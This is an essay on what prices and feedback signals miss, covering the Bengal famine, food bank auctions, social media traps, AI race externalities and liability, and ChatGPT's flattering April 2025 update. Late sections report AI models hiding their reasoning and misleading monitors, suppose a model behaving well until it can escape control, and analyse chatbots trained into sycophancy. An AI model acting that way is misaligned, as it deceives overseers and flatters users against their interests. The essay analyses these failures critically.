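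Calcutta's regular residents mostly escaped the famine. Employers and the government guaranteed food to more than a million employees and their dependants, and subsidized shops served others. Residents saw the famine when starving villagers walked into the city to look for food.

Hayek expected a high price to make people use less and producers bring more to market. In Bengal it also gave people a reason to keep rice off the market. The price of rice had more than doubled in a year, while the commercial interest rate in Calcutta was about 7%, so anyone who expected the price to keep rising could profit by waiting to sell. Sen argues that farmers and traders held back much more of the winter harvest than usual, which turned a moderate shortfall in the crop into a severe shortage in the market.

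The government did no better with its statistics. Officials kept estimating how much grain India needed and had. The shortages looked small next to a crop of 60 to 70 million tons, so the authorities in Delhi and London discounted the danger. In January 1943 the Viceroy, who governed India for Britain, told Bengal's premier to find more rice for Ceylon even if Bengal went short. Officials closer to the villages saw more, and one warned in April of a "major economic catastrophe". Hayek objected to totals because they hide the local facts that matter, in this case what a day's work could buy in a village.

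### Was there enough rice?

Some critics think that Sen greatly underestimated the crop failure. In an exchange of letters in 2011, Tauger and Sen argued over brown spot, a fungal disease of rice. Tauger cited records from two research stations, hundreds of miles apart, where none of fifteen winter varieties resisted the disease and yields often fell to a tenth of the previous year's. He also wrote that the weather had favored the fungus throughout Bengal, and that the famine inquiry's figures were based on crop forecasts. Sen replied that he had used a table with corrected yields, and that two stations could not represent 27 districts. He denied having said that the shortage was too small to matter, and wrote that supply had fallen a little while demand had risen a great deal. Bowbrick (2020), in *Toxic famine research and how it suppresses its critics*, goes much further and accuses Sen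 of systematically misrepresenting the evidence. He warns that a wrong theory of famine can kill people if governments act on it.

Hoarding is the weakest part of Sen's account. Well-paid workers can eat only so much more rice, so if the harvest was only slightly short, a lot of rice must have been stored somewhere. Ó Gráda (2010), in *'Sufficiency and Sufficiency and Sufficiency'*, doubts that it was. In June 1943 the provincial government enlisted 30,000 temporary workers to help local committees look for rice in the countryside. In August, officials visited 250,000 premises in Calcutta and neighboring Howrah. The searches turned up very little surplus rice. Of 622 prosecutions for hoarding and profiteering in July, only 43 concerned rice. Ó Gráda adds that if traders had been selling off large hidden stocks after the next harvest, prices should have fallen further than they did.

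He also points out that even a normal crop gave Bengal only about a pound of rice a day per adult man or the equivalent, which is less than 2,000 calories, so a modest shortfall could be deadly. His evidence makes a real shortage likely, but its size is still uncertain because nobody recorded how much rice was left from earlier harvests.

The government also bears some of the blame. During 1942, India's provinces banned grain exports, which stopped traders from moving grain to where prices were higher. Ó Gráda lists wholesale prices per maund in early June 1943 of about 30 rupees in one Bengal market, 18 in neighboring Bihar, 13 in the United Provinces and 6 in Sind. A central plan promised Bengal 370,000 tons of rice from the rest of India over a year, but only 44,000 tons arrived in the first seven months. The military removed boats that an invading Japanese army might use, which deprived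 many fishermen and boatmen of their living. When the provincial government capped the price of rice in August 1943, many dealers shut their shops. The war cabinet in London offered some wheat and barley that summer but refused in September to divert ships to carry grain.

Bengal is therefore a poor example of what free markets do in a famine. If traders had been able to move rice from Sind to Bengal, they would have made money and brought the price down. Sen himself counts the export bans among the causes of the famine. But he warns that free trade brings food to a famine area only if somebody there can pay for it. War spending kept the price high in Bengal, so free trade would have brought rice in. When a famine begins with a collapse in incomes, the price may hardly rise, and merchants may even ship food out, as they did from Ireland in the 1840s. Sen observes that Adam Smith's case for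 leaving the grain trade alone was about how well it meets market demand, which leaves out the needs of people without money.

Whichever account of the harvest is right, money and subsidies largely decided who went without food. Bengal's laborers stopped buying it because they had run out of money, whereas the toy maker in the tin example was the first to stop buying tin because toys were the least valuable use of the metal. A rising price excludes both kinds of buyer, and sellers have no reason to find out why a buyer stopped.

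### Bidding for food with invented money

Feeding America is a nonprofit that passes donated food to about 210 regional food banks in the United States. Until 2005 it used a queue to decide which food bank was offered each load. Each food bank's place depended on how much food it had received relative to its Goal Factor, a measure of need based mainly on the number of poor people in its area. When a truckload became available, Feeding America offered it to the food bank at the front, which had four to six hours to accept. If the food bank refused, the load still counted against its place in the queue.

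The queue gave each food bank almost exactly the share of food, by weight, set by its Goal Factor, but it counted a pound of potatoes the same as a pound of pasta. Feeding America also supplied only about a quarter of the food banks' stock and knew little about what else they had. It offered potatoes to the food bank in Idaho, which already had a warehouse full of them.

Canice Prendergast, an economist at the University of Chicago, joined a group of food bank directors, staff and academics to redesign Feeding America's system for allocating food. One director, John Arnold, told him, "I am a socialist. That's why I run a food bank." Selling the food for dollars would have revealed which food banks wanted pasta and which wanted fish. But *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks* (Prendergast, 2015) explains that the poorest areas may be the worst places to raise funds, so the neediest food banks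 could have ended up with the smallest budgets. Prendergast saw that prices could guide each food bank's choices while Feeding America set the budgets separately, according to need.

The group created a currency called shares, which food banks can spend only on food and other donated goods in the system. Prendergast (2017) describes the rules in *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor*. Each food bank received a starting budget in proportion to its Goal Factor. Twice every weekday, food banks submit sealed bids for truckloads, and the highest bidder pays what it bid. At midnight, Feeding America redistributes the shares spent that day among all the food banks in proportion to need. If they spend 10,000 shares in a day, a food bank with 1% of the total Goal Factor gets 100 shares, whether or not it bought anything. When the food supply grows over the longer term, Feeding America issues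 more shares to keep prices steady.

Several rules protect small food banks. Bids are sealed, so a large food bank cannot assign someone to watch the auction and outbid everyone at the last minute. Small food banks can borrow shares without interest, and two or more can bid together for a truckload that none could use alone. Bids can be negative for most goods, so a food bank can earn shares by collecting a load that nobody wants but the donor needs moved. A food bank can also sell food from its own stock and keep the shares it earns.

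Prices in the first six and a half years of bidding were very different from those in a supermarket. Cereal, pasta and diapers cost more than three times as much per pound as the median good, while fresh produce cost less than a tenth as much. A food bank could buy 49 pounds of produce for the price of one pound of cereal. Prendergast attributes the low price of produce to abundance rather than dislike. Many food banks already had so much from other donors that another truckload was worth almost nothing to them. Feeding America could not have calculated this price because it didn't know what each food bank already had.

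Food banks with good local donors saved their shares for cereal and pasta, or did not spend them all. This lowered the price of everything else, so food banks with few donors could buy more. From 2005 to 2011, these "food poor" banks received 66% more of the cheaper foods than they would have under the queue, and 10% more of the expensive ones.

The published version of *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks* (Prendergast, 2022) estimates that the new system increased the value of the food by 21%, or $115 million a year, and saved another $16 million a year in transport because food banks bought from closer donors. Small food banks obtained 72% more pounds per client than large ones, with little loss of nutrition. Donations rose by over 100 million pounds. Prendergast cautions in his earlier draft that it is hard to tell how much of that rise the auctions caused. The timing suggests they contributed,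 since 50 million pounds of the increase came in the first seven months. Arnold became one of the system's keenest users, and according to Marketplace's *How a market system helps Feeding America distribute food* (2025), food banks still use it.

Prendergast had helped design the system he was judging, but the economist Sam Altmann, in an independent study, also found a large benefit, equal to having 32.7% more food. Altmann attributes most of that benefit to offering food in batches instead of one load at a time. A method without prices might therefore have captured some of the gain if it let food banks compare many loads at once.

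### Changing the budgets and keeping the prices

Hughes's *Free Markets Help Food Banks Serve the Poor* presents the auctions as a success for free markets. Prendergast writes that it is probably best not to see them as "a victory for markets per se", because so much depended on the rules that protected fairness. The auctions kept three features of price feedback, since prices compressed information, bids used up shares, and food banks could refuse food. But Feeding America replaced the ordinary distribution of money with its own distribution of shares, and growers and processors do not earn shares for supplying food. The system can therefore direct donated pasta to the right place, but it gives a pasta factory no profit for making more.

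In Negishi's terms, Feeding America influenced the weights and let bidding determine the rest. This is much easier than the Soviet planner's problem of deciding what every product is worth in every place. Feeding America had to estimate need in 210 areas, but it did not have to know what a pound of cereal was worth in any of them. It still had to decide what counts as need, and food bank directors bid on behalf of hungry people, who hold no shares themselves.

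The two cases qualify the market argument's premise that markets serve human wants well. Markets can make very good use of scattered knowledge and still serve some people badly, because prices reflect wants in proportion to the money behind them. How well a market serves people therefore depends on who has money, and the price system does not ensure that people's money matches their needs.

Defenders of markets can reasonably reply that governments can give poor people money and leave prices alone. With another 20 rupees, the laborer can outbid the cattle owner, who then has a reason to find other feed. Nobody has to ration rice or decide what cattle should eat. By the second welfare theorem, redistributing wealth and then letting people trade can in principle lead to any efficient outcome. Sen also recommends public works and other ways of restoring purchasing power during a famine.

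Money helps only if it can draw food away from a less urgent use. If two hungry laborers want the last sack and each receives 20 rupees, the price rises and one of them still goes without. For this reason, Sen thinks a government also needs a large stock of food to distribute. India's 1883 Famine Code required both public works and relief, but the authorities never declared a famine in Bengal. The governor explained that they did not have enough food to provide the rations. A larger shortage of rice in Bengal would have made cash alone less effective.

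Redistribution also needs someone with the power to change the budgets and a reason to use it. Feeding America existed to feed the poor, while Bengal's wartime rulers put Calcutta's industries first. Ó Gráda recalls Sen's argument that famines are unlikely in democracies, where a free press and the prospect of losing an election push governments to act. He also cites research finding that Indian states with more newspaper readers and stronger electoral accountability gave more generous disaster relief. People too poor to influence sellers may still be able to influence a government by voting, and they would need that power most if AI took away their income from work.

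## Social media and the race to build AI: harms that no price carries

The needs of Bengal's laborers had little effect on the rice market because the laborers had so little money to bid. Markets also leave out people who take no part in a sale, since the price reflects only what the buyer and seller stand to gain or lose. Economists call a cost or benefit that falls on anyone else an externality.

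Suppose a hundred households share a valley, and each can save $10 a month by switching to a dirtier coal. The extra smoke from each household that switches does 20 cents of damage a month to every household, including its own. Switching therefore leaves a household $9.80 better off, whatever the others do. But if all hundred switch, each saves $10 and suffers $20 of damage, so everyone ends up $10 worse off, even though nobody was tricked or forced. A household that went back to clean coal on its own would lose another $9.80, so each has a reason to keep buying the dirty coal, and the coal merchant has a reason to order more of it.

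### Wanting an app and wishing it gone

Social media may work in a similar way. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) tested this in online experiments with American college students. The TikTok experiment had 371 users and 336 non-users, and the Instagram experiment had 235 users and 25 non-users.

The researchers first asked students how much money they would need to deactivate their account for four weeks while everyone else stayed on. To encourage honest answers, they said that a computer would draw a random offer, and that a student chosen for the study would get it only if it was at least the amount they had asked for. A student who needs $50 gains nothing by asking for $80, and would miss out if the offer was $60. The researchers then asked how much students would need if all the other participants at their university had also received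 offers to quit.

Finally, each student said whether every participant at the university should have to deactivate. The researchers would carry out the choice of one student, drawn at random, and compensate the others. Students who wanted everyone to quit then said whether they would turn down a sum of money offered for leaving things as they were. The largest sum they would turn down is, in effect, what they would pay for everyone to quit.

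| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment users wanted to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average payment users wanted if others also had offers to quit | $39 | $37 |
| Average amount users would pay for everyone to quit | $24 | $6 |
| Share of users who would pay for everyone to quit | 60% | 46% |
| Average amount non-users would pay for users to quit | $65 | $39 |

To see how the same person can want $55 to leave TikTok and pay $24 to abolish it, count a campus without TikTok as zero. For the average user, being on TikTok with everyone else is then worth −$24. Quitting alone would be $55 worse than that, or −$79. Bursztyn and colleagues write *u*(1, *X*) for the satisfaction of a user when a fraction *X* of other people use the app, and *u*(0, *X*) for that of someone who stays off it. There are two ways to measure what the app is worth to a user:

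- Compared with quitting alone: *u*(1, *X*) − *u*(0, *X*) = −24 − (−79) = $55
- Compared with a campus where nobody uses it: *u*(1, *X*) − *u*(0, 0) = −24 − 0 = −$24

A user is in what the researchers call a product market trap if the first figure is positive and the second is negative. Not every user is in one, since the median Instagram user would have wanted about $10 to accept a shutdown.

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) report in *Product market traps in social media* that among users who wanted the app gone, 76% on Instagram and 40% on TikTok gave fear of missing out as their main reason for staying. When they ran the same experiment with map apps, users put a positive value on the apps by both measures, and only 5% of students would have preferred a world without them, so the students did not simply dislike phones or technology companies.

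An agreement to quit together might not last. Users still wanted $39 to leave TikTok when other students had offers to leave too, which suggests that many would be tempted to return even if the network had fewer users. Each user might want everyone to keep the agreement but still have a reason to break it.

### How far to trust the dollar amounts

The mass shutdown never took place because the researchers had promised it only if they recruited two-thirds of the students at a university, and they did not reach that target anywhere. They concede that their approach came close to deception. Students in the Instagram experiment put the chance of reaching the target at 45% on average. Even if it had been reached, each student had only a tiny chance of being the one who decided, so they risked little by answering carelessly.

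The students who took part may also have liked the apps less than others did. Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part. Among Instagram users who declined, 39% would have preferred a world without the app, compared with 57% of those who took part. Answers also differed between questions. While 60% of TikTok users would pay to remove it from their campus for a month, only 33% said they would rather live in a world without it.

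The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has a broader objection to such valuations. In a national survey he describes in *Social media, wasting time, and product traps* (Sunstein, 2026), the median Facebook user would pay $5 a month to use the site but wanted $99 a month to stop. People often demand about twice as much to give something up as they would pay to get it, but this gap is far larger. Sunstein suspects that many low answers were protests against being charged for something that had always been free.

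The dollar amounts are therefore a poor guide to what an app is worth. The direction of the students' answers is more convincing. Reluctance to give up what they already had should have made them want money in exchange for accepting a shutdown, yet many would have turned down money to get one.

Aral, Benzell and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Social Media Network Effects*, asked 19,923 American users what they would need to be paid to quit alone, and valued Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and X at $78 to $101 per user per month. The high values in this larger survey need not contradict the study, because the students also put a high value on the apps when asked that question.

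Experiments on well-being have the same limitation. In one that Sunstein discusses, Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid Facebook users to leave for four weeks. The users became slightly happier and less anxious but knew less about politics, and the median user still wanted $86 to stay away for another month. Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, points out that people who quit in such trials still live among people who haven't, so the trials cannot measure how a teenager's life would change if her friends quit too. Felton concludes only that small effects in these trials do not rule out that social media caused the decline in teenagers' mental health.

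### When refusing is worse than accepting

The market argument relies on inferring what serves people from what they choose. When a student opens TikTok, her choice shows that she prefers using it to being the only one without it, but not that she prefers it to a campus without TikTok, because nobody can sell her that option.

She still has the right to refuse and can delete the app whenever she likes. But this right fully protects people only if refusing leaves them as well off as if the seller had never appeared. Refusing an offer of tin leaves a toy maker no worse off than before the offer, but a student who refuses TikTok is worse off than she was before her classmates joined. Duettmann's claim that voluntary dealings tend to leave nobody worse off therefore fails even for people who accept the deal.

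A social media platform can profit by making it more painful to stay away, even though a company should lose money when it fails its users. *How do social media platforms trap users in networks* (Donaldson, 2026) describes a model by the economists Robert Akerlof, Richard Holden and DJ Thornton in which people who enjoy status join first, and others follow as staying away becomes more painful. The platform can enlarge its network by intensifying the competition for likes and followers, even if this makes users worse off. Between 2019 and 2021, Instagram tested hiding the number of likes on posts. Researchers found that this reduced loneliness and bad moods, but Instagram made hiding them optional instead of the default.

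It is unclear how common such traps are. In a survey in a 2023 draft by Bursztyn and colleagues, 44% of people who had bought luxury brands said they would prefer a world without any of those brands, though no money depended on their answers. For products more like map apps, the fact that people use them is much better evidence that they benefit. A separate problem is that a product may change what its users want.

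### Why AI companies keep racing

James D. Miller, the economist who wrote *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers*, sees the danger of an uncontrollable AI as an externality that is unusually hard to fix. He starts with a noisy bakery, whose neighbors can bargain with it or accept free bread. If its smoke spreads across a city, too many people are affected to bargain, at least until AI agents can do it for them. But the city government can measure and limit the smoke. Pollution that crosses borders requires governments to cooperate. If the benefits come now and the harm comes decades later, politicians have little reason to act. The problem is even harder to fix if people disagree about whether there is any harm.

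Miller argues that AI risk has all of these difficulties. The danger is global, delayed and disputed, while the profits are immediate and could reach trillions of dollars. Each company expects a rival to overtake it if it slows down. A researcher who resigns expects someone almost as good to take the job, so resigning hardly reduces the risk. The race could therefore continue even if all the participants believed it was leading to human extinction and would give up a good deal of wealth to make that less likely.

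Executives and researchers would die in such a catastrophe too, so this reasoning must also assume that they think the danger is small, or that a rival would build the same AI anyway. Otherwise racing would make no sense to them, because nobody would trade their life for a larger market share. A household in the valley, by contrast, lost only 20 cents from its own smoke. The belief that a rival would build the AI anyway is less plausible when only a few companies are in the lead, since each can then affect the outcome. A small group can also reach an agreement more easily than millions of TikTok users. Miller suggests allowing AI companies to collude to slow the race, although he admits that they might become too powerful.

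Recent reporting shows that many people inside the companies do see a danger. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at both companies. They said many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their most powerful models, which have been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some of these models have hidden their reasoning or written misleading explanations for the people monitoring them. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want to stop training new models. Employees also told Mills they fear executives will put profits ahead of safety.

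The sources are anonymous, and "many" could mean a small share of the staff. Their fear also doesn't measure the risk. The companies replied that they do hold back. OpenAI has adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it had delayed training a recent model to improve security.

But their leaders' public statements fit Miller's account. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praised his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits. Anthropic's head of alignment wrote that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". Leaders who believed their own company could solve the problem by slowing down would have less reason to want limits on everyone.

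Customers can do little about this, because they cannot refuse a model that a company keeps for its own use. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

### Putting a price on smoke

Defenders of markets have a good answer to externalities in general, which is to add the missing price. In the valley, each household that burns dirty coal does $19.80 of damage to the other 99. If the government taxes dirty coal by that amount, a household that would have gained $9.80 by switching to it now loses $10, so it keeps burning clean coal. The government doesn't have to ban anything or know how each family heats its home.

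The United States applied this idea to sulfur dioxide, a gas from coal-burning power plants that causes acid rain. EPA's *Program Basics* (2024) describes the emissions trading program that a 1990 law created. The government capped total emissions and issued allowances, each permitting a plant to emit one ton. Suppose one plant can remove a ton for $100 and another for $500. If the first removes an extra ton and sells its spare allowance to the second for $300, each is $200 better off and total emissions stay the same. The regulator does not need to know either plant's costs, so the program uses scattered knowledge in the way Hayek admired.

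In 2008, power plants emitted 7.6 million tons of sulfur dioxide, about half the 1990 level. Power Magazine reported that all 3,572 generating units in the emissions trading program had enough allowances to cover their emissions, and that allowances cost an average of $179 a ton. The number of scrubbers, which remove sulfur from exhaust gases, rose from 246 to 295 in a year.

Schmalensee and Stavins conclude in *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* that the system performed well, though not entirely by design. Part of the savings came from the earlier deregulation of railroads, which made it cheaper to ship low-sulfur coal. The government had also acted "for the wrong reason", since it wanted to stop acid rain but the larger benefit was to people's lungs. This mistake did little harm, because cutting sulfur dioxide emissions reduced both problems.

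Court decisions and new regulations later caused the allowance market to collapse. Emissions kept falling for years, but in 2025 they rose by more than 18%, from about 597,000 tons to 705,000, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' summary of E&E News' *Air pollution spikes as Trump doubles down on coal power*. Emissions were still less than a tenth of the 2008 level. The original program could do little to prevent the rise because its national limit of about 9 million tons was by then far above what the plants emitted. A price that depends on a legal limit works only while the government keeps the limit tight.

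Taxes may also fail to get people to leave a network. In the TikTok example, staying on is worth −$24 to the average student and quitting alone is worth −$79. With a tax of $40, staying would be worth −$64, so the student would pay the tax and remain. Only a tax above $55 would make quitting alone better than staying. Akerlof, Holden and Thornton similarly conclude that a tax equal to the harm each user does may not be enough, and that breaking up a bad network may take a much higher tax or a ban.

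### Liability and insurance for AI developers

A sensor in a smokestack can measure sulfur dioxide, but no similar instrument exists for the danger of an AI system, so proposals to price that danger usually rely on liability. Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm its system does even if the developer took reasonable care. The developer therefore has a reason to look for precautions that a court would never have thought to require.

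Juries have begun to hold social media companies liable. A New Mexico jury ordered Meta, Instagram's owner, to pay $375 million for misleading users about safety and failing to protect children, and a Los Angeles jury held Meta and Google liable for designing products to addict young users. Both companies said they would appeal. But these verdicts came long after the platforms had spread, and a company may give less weight to a penalty that is so distant and uncertain.

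Compulsory insurance would put a price on the danger of an AI system before anyone was hurt. A developer would need a policy before it could train or release a powerful model. The insurer, with its own money at risk, would inspect the developer's safety measures and charge a higher premium for a riskier system.

This could work well for harms that insurers can pay for, such as fraud or damage to a hospital's computers, but less well for a catastrophe. Suppose a company can earn an extra $10 billion by skipping some safety tests, and doing so raises the chance of a $100 trillion catastrophe by one in a thousand. The expected harm is $100 billion, ten times the gain. But if the company has only $1 trillion in assets, that is the most it can pay, so its expected liability is $1 billion and it still comes out ahead by skipping the tests.

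Insurance does not close this gap, because no insurer could pay $100 trillion either, and nobody would be left to make a claim if the catastrophe killed everyone. A policy would have a limit, and the premium would cover losses only up to that limit.

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed a way around this. When an AI system causes an accident that could have been much worse, courts would add punitive damages for the catastrophe the developer risked. Suppose there are 10,000 such accidents for every catastrophe. If the developer pays an extra $10 billion for each accident, it will pay on average the full $100 trillion per catastrophe, in amounts a large company can afford. But if there are only 100 such accidents for every catastrophe, each charge would have to be $1 trillion, and the first would bankrupt the company.

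The court would also have to estimate that ratio, and people who study AI disagree widely about the probability of catastrophe. If skipping the tests adds a risk of one in a thousand, a premium that covered the full harm would be $100 billion, and the company would run the tests. If the added risk is one in 100,000, the premium would be $1 billion, and the company would skip them. Records of past catastrophes can't show which figure is right. Developers would prefer the insurer with the lowest estimate, so competition could drive premiums down without making anyone safer.

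A government could avoid estimating the probability by limiting something it can measure, such as the computing power used to train a model. But computing power tracks harm much less closely than sulfur does. Developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same computing power, so a fixed limit would allow increasingly dangerous systems.

Car insurers can correct their estimates because they see many crashes every year, and none is large enough to stop people from learning from it. Small accidents might also give an AI developer useful warnings, but only if they have the same causes as a large accident would. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people would "be able to trick us successfully". A model that behaved well until it was powerful enough to escape control would produce no insurance claims before then, so insurers might lower its premiums while the danger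 grew.

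## ChatGPT's flattering update of April 2025: human feedback without a price

In April 2025 OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that made the chatbot flatter its users, then withdrew it within days. The company had trained this version partly on users' approval and released it partly because the people who tried it liked it. A click of approval is a different signal from a purchase, though a company that follows its customers' reactions this closely may seem to be under market discipline.

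### How a chatbot learns from ratings

A language model first learns to continue text, which does not make it a helpful assistant. To train it further, developers show people two answers to the same question and ask which is better. They then fit a reward model, a second program that gives each answer A a score, r_A. The scores have to predict people's choices through a formula named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry:

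P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being preferred. If A's score is higher by 1, A's chance is 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%. A lead of 2 raises it to 88%.

The program adjusts the scores after each choice. Suppose it gave A a 73% chance of being picked. If the rater picks A, the program widens the gap between the scores in proportion to its error, 0.27. If the rater picks B, the error is 0.73, so the program narrows the gap by a larger amount. The adjustments cancel out once raters pick A 73% of the time. Because the reward model learns what high-scoring answers have in common, it can also score answers that nobody has rated.

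The chatbot then writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. This can turn a slight preference among raters into a fixed habit in the chatbot. Suppose 60% of raters pick a flattering answer over a candid one. The flattering answer's score is then higher by 0.41, the natural logarithm of 60/40. A chatbot that simply maximized its score would flatter everyone, including the 40% who preferred the candid answer.

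Developers usually penalize the chatbot for straying from its earlier behavior, but a light penalty has little effect. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the best strategy multiplies the odds of flattery by (60/40)^10, or about 58. A model that used to flatter half the time would then flatter 98% of the time.

### What OpenAI changed, and what it missed

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals at once. These cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's rules, and whether users like it. The April update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, included better use of memory and fresher data. It also added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers.

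Each change in the update had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI initially assessed that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding in check sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree. A small change in weights can have this effect. Suppose a candid answer scores 5 on the other signals and 2 on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, while a flattering one scores 4 on each. If the total reward is a weighted average, the flattering answer wins once the thumbs ratings carry more than a third of the weight.

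| Weight on thumbs | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5 + 0.8 = 5.8 | 4 + 1.6 = 5.6 |
| 0.6 | 5 + 1.2 = 6.2 | 4 + 2.4 = 6.4 |

Somebody at the company has to choose these weights, much as Soviet planners had to choose what each product was worth.

Before the release, automated tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had doubts about its tone and style, and some said its behavior "felt" slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy before, but none of the release tests measured it. OpenAI chose to rely on the users' approval over the testers' impressions.

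The release began on Thursday, April 24, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. After seeing this behavior, OpenAI had changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, by Sunday. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

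OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its release process and promised to let concerns about a model's behavior block a launch even when trials with users look good. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction and let users choose among several personalities.

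These accounts come from OpenAI itself and don't say how heavily the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were weighted, so it is hard to tell how much they contributed. OpenAI says only that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. User feedback also helped expose the problem, because OpenAI was monitoring it, among other things, that weekend. Written complaints from people who had used the chatbot for several days apparently gave OpenAI better information than the thumb ratings did.

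### What flattery does to users

Other companies' models flatter people too. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum members had decided that the poster was in the wrong in all 2,000, but the models told posters they were not at fault in 51% of cases.

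The researchers then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who talked to a flattering version rated themselves 25% more in the right than those who talked to one that didn't flatter, and they were 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the flattering version's answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

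In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave one model different instructions and measured how well it resisted a simulated user who kept insisting on a wrong answer.

| Instructions to the model | Agreed with the user's stated views | Accurate under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Put accuracy first | 54.8% | 81.9% |
| None | 71.7% | 59.6% |
| Put agreement first | 89.5% | 8.7% |

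About 400 people then discussed policy or worked on emails with one of these versions or a more mildly flattering one. They found the accurate version less respectful and satisfying than the others. But the version they used had no detectable effect on how often they changed their opinions or how good their emails were.

The most reassuring evidence comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026). About 1,500 Americans each made ten decisions, such as how much to save or how much to give a stranger. Before each decision they said which way they were leaning, and before most of them they talked to a chatbot. Of the arguments an ordinary chatbot raised, 62% supported the user's leaning. But the chats moved people away from it, bringing those with opposite leanings closer together by about a fifth of the usual spread in choices. People also became more accurate in tasks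 with a correct answer. Of the 249 researchers asked for predictions, 82% expected the chats to push people further apart.

But when the chatbot was instructed to flatter people by making them feel confident in their leaning, the share of supporting arguments rose to 77% and the moderating effect almost disappeared.

The two sets of results are compatible. Cheng and colleagues compared flattering AI with candid AI, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared it with no AI, and flattering advice can be better than no advice but worse than candid advice. Pride also affects savings decisions less than it affects quarrels, and Conlon and Schwardmann allow that flattery may do more harm in personal matters like quarrels.

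### A rating compared with a purchase

A chatbot developer that relies on ratings has only part of the price feedback that a tin seller has.

| Feature | Buying a product | Rating an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Compression | The price reflects many people's wants and the costs of supply | The score reflects how much raters like the answer |
| Costly bids | Money spent on one thing is not available for another | A rating uses up no budget and rules out no alternative |
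| Right to refuse | A buyer can walk away from every offer | A rater asked to compare two answers has to favor one, even if both are bad |
| Profit and loss | A seller who disappoints buyers loses money | A low score changes the model but costs the developer nothing directly |
| Repeated correction | Buyers can use a product before they buy it again | Ratings arrive constantly, but often before the user has acted on the advice |
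| Mutual need | The seller needs the buyer's money | The developer needs the rater's opinion, and perhaps a subscription |

Because rating an answer costs nothing, ratings do not show how strongly people feel. Suppose 60 users find a flattering answer slightly more pleasant and would each pay 10 cents extra for it. Another 40 are about to sign a lease or see a doctor, and a candid answer is worth $5 more to each of them. In a comparison of the two answers, flattery wins 60 to 40. If they had to pay, the first group would offer $6 in total and the second $200. In a market, each group could buy the answer it wanted, so no single answer would have to win.

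One advantage of ratings over bids is that a poor user's click counts as much as a rich user's, whereas Bengal's laborers hardly counted in the rice market. But the people who click may differ from those who don't, and someone who rates a hundred answers can have a hundred times the influence of someone who rates one.

Users may also rate an answer before they can tell whether it helped them. A canner who buys bad tin finds out when the cans leak, and buys elsewhere next time. Someone whose chatbot praises a plan to quit their job may click thumbs-up that evening and find out months later that the plan was foolish. By then the click has gone into the training data, and the user can't easily take it back. OpenAI's promise to weigh long-term satisfaction is meant to fix this, but the company must then work out which of many conversations left a user better off.

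### Would customers pay for candor?

Subscriptions supply some of what ratings lack, because users pay for them and can cancel or switch to a rival chatbot. But one monthly fee covers help with code, recipes, letters and quarrels. If a user asks 200 questions for $20, one flattering answer is unlikely to affect whether she renews. If she does cancel, the company learns that something was wrong but can't tell what from the cancellation alone.

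She would also have to notice the flattery. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) cites research by Noshin and colleagues finding that users are unlikely to notice it when it happens.

A user may want to be flattered. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people talk briefly to three unlabeled chatbots. One affirmed what they said, one stayed neutral and one challenged them. When asked which they would most want to continue with, 54.6% chose the affirming one. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging one were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

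Conlon and Schwardmann found that people's liking for flattery has a limit. Their participants rated the more flattering chatbot as slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again. The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, so people may like about as much flattery as companies now supply. The two economists also sent the same questions to 54 other models from eight companies. Every model gave more supporting than opposing arguments, but they found no significant rise in sycophancy since 2024.

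Competition therefore does not seem to be making chatbots more and more flattering, though it has not made them candid either. It could still help the 45% of Ibrahim and colleagues' participants who preferred another style, since a rival could make money by selling them a chatbot they like better. A company that trains a single personality on everyone's ratings has a harder time serving them. But the participants in both experiments chose among chatbots that were free to them, so their choices are only a rough guide to what they would buy.

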